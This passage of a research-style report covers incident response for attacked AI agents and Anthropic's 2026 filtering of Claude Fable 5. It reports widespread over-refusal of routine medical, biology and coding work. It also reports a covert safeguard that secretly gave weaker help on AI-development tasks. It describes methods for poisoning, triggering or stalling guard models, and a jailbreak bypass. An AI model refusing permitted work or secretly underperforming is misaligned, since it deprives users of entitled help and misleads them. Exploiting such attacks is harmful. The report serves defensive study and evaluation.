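1. Revoke credentials. The operator cancels the agent's tokens for email, calendars and storage and prevents it from getting new ones. This also stops an attacker who has copied a token to another computer.
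2. Block outgoing traffic. A proxy or firewall outside the agent's machine refuses its connections, so a program that is still running cannot send files to a server that requires no token.
3. Stop queued work. The operator freezes unsent emails, scheduled tasks and messages to other agents. Freezing them preserves evidence and lets the operator release the legitimate ones later.
4. Preserve logs and memory. The operator copies the conversation, the documents the agent retrieved, its memory and the state of its sandbox before shutting the sandbox down. The logs should already be on another machine where the agent cannot change them.
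5. Clean stored text before restart. The operator removes planted instructions from memory, configuration files and shared documents, or restores earlier copies.

The operator should be able to repeat these steps safely if one fails halfway, and should practise them before an incident. Speed matters most in the first three, because an agent that sends 20 emails a minute will send another 200 during a ten-minute delay.

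Deleting the conversation would skip most of this work. In the earlier example, deleting Monday's conversation on Thursday would leave copies of the planted text in the recruiter's preferences, in an email to a client and in the client's retrieval store. It might also destroy the only record of which CV the text came from. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that fixing such an incident may require changing memory entries, retrieval filters, tool permissions or data sources, and sometimes using a different version of the model.

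Restoring Sunday's copy of the memory would remove the planted note, but also every useful note from Monday to Thursday. If the software had recorded the source of each note, the operator could delete only those that came from the CV. The operator also has to clean the document store, and someone has to warn the client to clean its own.

A wrongly quarantined user loses access to her agent and every task it was running. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore suggest a milder quarantine for uncertain cases, in which the agent keeps its session but can only simulate actions or carry them out with approval. This does not stop malicious programs that are already running, so the operator still needs to restrict the agent's network access and revoke its short-lived credentials.

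### Restricting or withdrawing the model

If an attack works for many users, quarantining them one at a time may be too slow. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the measures a developer can take with a model already in use into five categories. The paper mainly addresses catastrophic risks, but many of the measures also suit smaller incidents.

| Category | Examples | Legitimate users affected |
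|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block certain users, or admit only approved ones | Anyone wrongly blocked or not yet approved |
| Access frequency limits | Cap prompts, function calls, users or applications | Heavy users and automated services |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter replies, shorten the context, reset sessions, reduce autonomy | Everyone who relies on the feature |
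| Use case restrictions | Prohibit high-stakes uses, limit tools | Customers with those uses |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it | Everyone |

A developer can combine these measures. Resetting sessions after a set number of prompts interrupts a jailbreak that builds up gradually, but leaves persistent memory in place. The developer could therefore reset sessions for all users and disable memory only for accounts under suspicion.

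O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the choice with an invented case. Someone leaks a powerful model, and people use it to develop attacks on the filters of another company's model. The paper calls these attacks prompt injections, although the attackers are users trying to get forbidden answers. The company's software automatically removes every user it flags. But many attacks go undetected, and the company's model gives out dangerous information, including a way to develop airborne rabies.

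The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers and security testers, but withdraws it completely because the leaked model could help attackers break into those users' accounts. Customers with safety-critical services switch to less capable systems or human operators. The company then uses a copy of the leaked model to train its detectors, tests the result and restores the service.

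Automatic removal fails in this case because it depends on the same filter that the attackers have learned to evade. It removes people whose attacks the filter recognises and leaves the more successful attackers online.

In a second invented case, a higher limit on prompts per hour makes autonomous agents practical, and some people use them for cyberattacks and political destabilisation. The developer restores the old limit but exempts previously approved customers in critical services such as energy. This milder response works because the danger depends on the number of prompts, whereas in the rabies case a single answer could be enough to cause harm.

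The paper's procedure has four stages (preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery) and draws on a 2012 US National Institute of Standards and Technology guide to computer security incidents. Much of the preparation concerns customers. Their contracts should allow the developer to restrict the model, and the developer should help them arrange a fallback. Some restrictions should start automatically because an attack can spread before staff can meet, but staff also need a way to act when the monitoring misses something.

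Shutting down a model becomes more disruptive as more services depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers could have built products on either. They worry that companies will hesitate longer once a shutdown would break customers' products or send those customers to competitors. Developers also cannot use most of these measures on models whose parameters anyone can download, because they cannot control other people's copies.

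### Attackers who trigger the response

An attacker can also try to make a filter flag legitimate requests, so that the service refuses or suspends other users. The poisoning attack described earlier did this by contaminating a filter's training data, but planted text can have the same effect without any retraining.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, imagined an attacker who alters the prompt template on a user's computer, through a software flaw or by tricking the user into installing a doctored one. The user's software adds the template to every request, so one short text in it can block all of them. They used Llama Guard 3's public parameters to search for texts that made it flag safe requests. About 30 characters were enough to block more than 97% of safe requests. Banning a list of toxic words from the text made it longer but no less effective.

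The attack was much weaker against GPT-4o, whose parameters are secret. Fewer than 16% of attempts succeeded when the researchers could only send prompts and read the replies. They also tested two existing defences on the guard models. The defences reduced the number of blocked requests, but the guard models then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of ordinary ones, so they were no longer useful as filters.

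By 2026, researchers could block requests to newer models without access to the user's computer. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) added documents to the collections that question-answering systems search. Each document linked the subject of one harmless question to an invented risk, such as a court order against identifying someone. The documents contained no instruction to refuse, but the model's safety training often led it to refuse the question.

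The researchers tested nine models on 200 questions from each of three collections, leaving out questions that a model could not answer without the attack. Under attack, GPT-5.2 refused or failed to answer 68.5% to 94.5% of the remaining questions, depending on the collection. When a prompt-injection filter screened the new documents first, the attack still blocked an average of 62.1% of answers across the nine models. The filter looked for hidden instructions, but these documents read like ordinary legal or encyclopaedic text.

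Li and colleagues developed the documents on a different model and never queried the systems they attacked. But each document targets one question, so an attacker has to predict what people will ask. This is easy in some services. For example, a rival who knows recruiters will ask about a candidate could upload a false record that makes the assistant refuse to discuss her. If the recruiters share a document store, all of them will get the refusal.

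Planted text can also delay a filter instead of triggering it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, studied guard models that write out a safety analysis before each of an agent's actions. They planted text that resembled the outline of such an analysis. The guard models filled in the outline, producing 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual across eight models. A separate prompt-injection classifier gave the planted texts a score below 0.001, so it would not have stopped them.

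The delay affected other agents when they shared a guard model. In one test, four agents took turns using it. A single agent with a planted document occupied it for more than 12 minutes, and the others waited between 113 and 146 seconds. The system completed 23.3% fewer tasks in a given time.

A time limit prevents endless delays, but the operator has to decide whether to block or allow an action when its check runs out of time. Zhou and colleagues tested both options with a shopping agent on ten tasks, with a limit of 30 seconds per check. With blocking, the software stopped 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks, compared with five without an attack. When the software allowed the actions instead, the agent completed six tasks, but in one of them it submitted a payment without any review. With only ten tasks, the differences in completed tasks may be due to chance, so the blocked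 actions and the unreviewed payment are clearer evidence that each option has a drawback.

Zhou and colleagues warn that a more capable guard model may be no safer, because it follows the planted outline more faithfully. Their results are mixed. In the shopping test, the attack slowed the small GPT-4o-mini 27.6-fold but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only 6.9-fold.

None of these experiments tested suspension, but an attacker could use it to lock out legitimate users. If the recruiting service suspended anyone whose context contained three flagged passages, an applicant could lock out a recruiter by sending her three doctored CVs. To prevent this, the software should record whether each flagged passage came from the user or from a document, and count only the user's own prompts towards suspension. It can quarantine a flagged document and let the recruiter continue with other candidates.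 An attacker could still get a rival's CV quarantined, so someone has to review quarantined documents.

If each session is isolated with its own queue and reserved computing capacity, an overlong safety check delays only the session that opened the planted text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend separate queues and limits on tokens and tool calls. When a check runs out of time, the software can let the agent keep reading and drafting but hold back emails and payments until another check or a person approves them.

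## Emergency filtering of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic applied several of these responses to Claude Fable 5. It sent flagged requests to a fallback, suspended the model for all users after the US government objected to a jailbreak, and restored it with a retrained classifier. Most published figures come from Anthropic, though outside researchers have since measured how often the filters interrupt legitimate work.

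### A deliberately broad filter at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at first only a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure could use it. Fable 5 was open to everyone, with classifiers that looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (collecting a model's replies to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the software told the user.

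The biology filter was especially broad because Anthropic was no longer sure which requests were dangerous. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and it did better than specialised models even though Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

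Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the company's general approach, a "safety margin" in which classifiers block harmful requests, ambiguous requests and some that are probably harmless. In terms of the threshold rule described earlier, Anthropic chose a low threshold because it considered a missed attack far worse than a wrongful block. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier Anthropic model.

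The margin also makes some jailbreaks less useful. An attacker who disguises a request just well enough to pass the classifier may only get answers to questions inside the margin, which are unlikely to help with an attack. Dangerous requests need a much stronger disguise to pass.

After the model returned in July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block. In this list, an exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a system.

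| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
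| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, security training | Allow, although the margin causes some wrongful blocks |

Under this policy, a classifier can work as intended and still block legitimate work. A penetration tester with a signed contract falls into the second category, so she gets the fallback. This is a false positive from her perspective, but Anthropic considers it a correct decision because the text of her request does not prove that she has permission.

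At launch, Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes fallbacks for real attacks, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also counts a session with several flagged requests only once, and it averages over people who do very different work. The average could be below 5% even if 3% of sessions concerned biology and every one of them triggered a fallback.

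Tests before the launch suggested that the filters were hard to defeat. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. One external partner tried individual harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak methods, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test, and Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks completely.

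### Complaints about routine work

Users began reporting wrongful blocks on the first day. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026), an article on a personal website, collects several of these reports. A developer typed "hi" into Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the software switched the conversation to Opus 4.8. Other users reproduced this. An immunology professor found that the word "cancer" triggered the biology filter, and a botanist could not get help with calculations about photosynthesis. Another developer was blocked while trying to check the security of their own code.

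Security researchers had similar complaints. *I guardrail di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force wrote that Fable 5 refused anything even loosely connected with security, including reading a blog post. Security researcher Matt Suiche thought the filter was reacting to keywords, which would fit the tests described earlier, where filters overreacted to words common in attacks. This does not explain why the filter reacted to the greeting, but a coding agent's context also contains instructions and files, and something in those may have triggered the classifier.

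These reports show what kinds of mistakes the filters made but not how often they made them, because people whose requests went through had little reason to post about it. Still, even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, without telling the affected users. When the software detected such work, for example on the infrastructure for training a large model, Fable 5 still replied but gave less effective help. Anthropic disclosed this in its *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and safety tests.

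In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the original description. Anthropic planned to weaken the replies by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, or fine-tuning a small part of its parameters. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser. Lambert was appalled that Anthropic could reduce his access without his knowledge. Ball thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that the company could still use its best model for the same research, so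 the restriction would increase its lead.

Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within about two days. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the model's programming interface (API) would receive a reason for the refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for initially hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what it blocks, so it has to withstand many attempts, and that takes time to build. Anthropic thought it could release a hidden safeguard sooner and target it more narrowly, with very few false positives.

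The automated attacks on published filters described earlier support the first part of this argument, because they improved by using the filters' responses. Secrecy withholds some of that information from attackers, but also from legitimate users, who cannot rephrase a request, complain or switch to another model if they do not know that a filter has intervened. They may also blame their own code for a bad result. Without complaints, the operator loses one of the main ways to discover false positives, so a low estimate of wrongful interventions becomes harder to check.

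Determined developers would probably have detected the hidden safeguard before long, because they could compare Fable 5's answers with another model's and knew from the system card what to look for. However, Anthropic warned that the visible version might produce more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

The change did not satisfy Willison, who wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Mowshowitz considered the restriction legitimate and only the secrecy a serious mistake. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert credited the company for acting quickly but wrote that this did not fully repair the broken trust.

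### The bypass and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The researchers' report reached the US government, which issued an export control directive on 12 June.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the company's account of that day. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and took effect immediately. It prohibited access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

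According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company later tested weaker models and found that many, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, also spotted these flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin, and that a general rule of withdrawing models over such narrow findings would stop nearly all new releases.

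This comparison is strong evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that finds simple flaws in one codebase might find harder ones in another, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no such ability. The government's reasoning is harder to assess because its letter, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the security concern. The government may also have been worried about more than this jailbreak. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

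### The retrained classifier and the return

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

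Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model's answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. This rate applies only to the known technique, not to revised versions. Anthropic also writes that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed both were extraordinarily strong.

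The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic disclosed this but gave no rate, so programmers cannot tell how often to expect an extra fallback.

If the company is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, attackers gained almost nothing from the bypass, and blocking it prevented almost no harm. The threshold rule would then justify no extra wrongful blocks. The new classifier's main benefit would have been that it satisfied the government and so restored every user's access to Fable 5. If the technique could have unlocked more than Amazon's examples showed, the filter may also have prevented real attacks.

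This single episode shows that a narrow bypass can take a widely used model offline, and that a developer can build a filter and restore the service in less than three weeks. It also shows that a filter for one technique can affect ordinary programmers. Anthropic's admission of this is fairly credible because it does not flatter the company. The episode does not show whether the suspension or the filter prevented any attacks, because there is no public count of people who used the technique before the suspension, and no comparison with a period in which the model stayed online without the new filter.

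### A scale for judging jailbreaks

The dispute over the bypass was partly about its severity, which the industry had no common way to measure. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
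| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

The first two axes measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. The sum of the scores determines a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

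If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. For example, suppose someone publicly posts a prompt that makes a model write a simple program for finding open connections on a network. The prompt works every time, but free programs already do this, so the jailbreak adds no capability.

The assessment compares what a jailbreak enables with what other tools can do on the day of the assessment. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been severe, assuming nothing else could find it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero today.

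Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a single result is dangerous enough by itself, if there is no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those already being used to cripple power grids or banks, it would begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. For less severe ones, it would presumably have more time to test a filter on legitimate requests before releasing it. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

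If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the draft would rate the Amazon technique CJS-0 and so would not call for an emergency response. The rating depends heavily on the first axis. The developer chooses which weaker models to test and how to prompt them, and it has a commercial interest in a low score. A government would need to be able to repeat the tests before relying on the result. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response for independent testing.

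A zero can also understate a jailbreak's potential. As described earlier, government testers once used an automated system to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. The rule about combinations lets assessors account for this, but only if they suspect that a minor finding could lead to a worse one.

### Measurements from outside Anthropic

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran Fable 5 as a coding agent on 89 programming and system administration tasks. They ran each task three times at each of three levels of security restrictions, for a total of 801 trials. At least one request fell back to Opus 4.8 in 27.6% of the trials, compared with 20.9% in Anthropic's own tests on the same set of tasks. Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of all requests, and in 12.9% of trials it did all the work.

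The tasks are legitimate exercises, so these fallbacks measure false positives more closely than Anthropic's figure of 5% of sessions does. But some of the tasks involve cracking passwords or finding security flaws, which most programmers rarely do, and an agent makes many requests per task. The researchers pinned some of their software versions in mid-July, so they probably tested the retrained classifier, while Anthropic's 20.9% dates from the launch. The retraining, the security restrictions or other details of the set-up may each explain part of the difference.

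A fallback does not always produce an answer. In one protein design task, Opus 4.8 received every request and refused the task. Seven of the 801 trials ended with a refusal of some kind.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the biology filter before the August update. Fable 5 refused some questions in six of the eight medical question sets.

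| Question set | Questions | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions with images | 400 | 8.0% |
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions in text | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedQA, medical licensing exams | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA, questions about research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| PathVQA, images of tissue samples | 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench, diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |

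Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the text questions. In MedQA, 92.3% of the questions Fable 5 refused came from the basic science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of the questions it answered. When the researchers removed the description of a clinical setting from the refused RareBench questions, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of them.

Okonkwo and colleagues found these refusals hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of a filter against dangerous biology, but Anthropic had announced at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back. Given that policy, it is more surprising that Fable 5 answered over 80% of the licensing questions than that it refused some. The results come from a single run, and the researchers could not see which safeguard caused each refusal.

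Davidovich and colleagues also saw no fallback to Opus 4.8. All 1,945 refusals came back under Fable 5's name, and most of those the researchers examined closely contained no text. A likely explanation is that the researchers used the API, where developers have to request the fallback. If a company overlooks this setting, its users get refusals where users of Anthropic's own apps would get an answer from Opus 4.8.

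That setting can matter more than the filter's error rate. Opus 4.8 answered 95.0% of the MedQA questions correctly, so a medical student who got the fallback would have lost very little. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures. It also reports a test of long agent tasks in which flagged work went to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate on that test was 22.0%, only slightly below the 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed itself. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, but the comparison suggests that a capable fallback makes a wrongful flag much less harmful.

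### The August update and later models

On 7 August, Anthropic released a narrower biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in the company's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should notice the drop mainly when asking everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks.

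Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, its written rules, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. After experts inside and outside the company commented on the rules, Anthropic produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

The 85% reduction applies only to biology fallbacks, not cybersecurity ones. Some of the remaining biology fallbacks were intentional, because Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Fable 5 therefore remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it did not publish catch rates from before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the reduction came from weaker security.

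In the update, Anthropic defended its original choice by arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. Under the broad filter, biologists could still use Opus 4.8, which had been the company's best generally available model. This argument is convincing for the release as a whole, but it depends on Anthropic narrowing the filter soon afterwards, which took about two months for everyday biology questions.

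By August, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model with less biological ability than Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 has no fallback for biology, and that its cybersecurity requests fall back less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5 uses the two-stage design described earlier, a probe followed by a second model. The checks cover everything Opus 5 reads, including files, memory and search results. They can therefore catch planted instructions, but a stranger's document could also cause a user's request to go to a weaker model.

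Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, still has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). For people who work in the blocked areas, Anthropic has introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Verification lets Anthropic establish who is asking, which no classifier can reliably determine from the text of a prompt.
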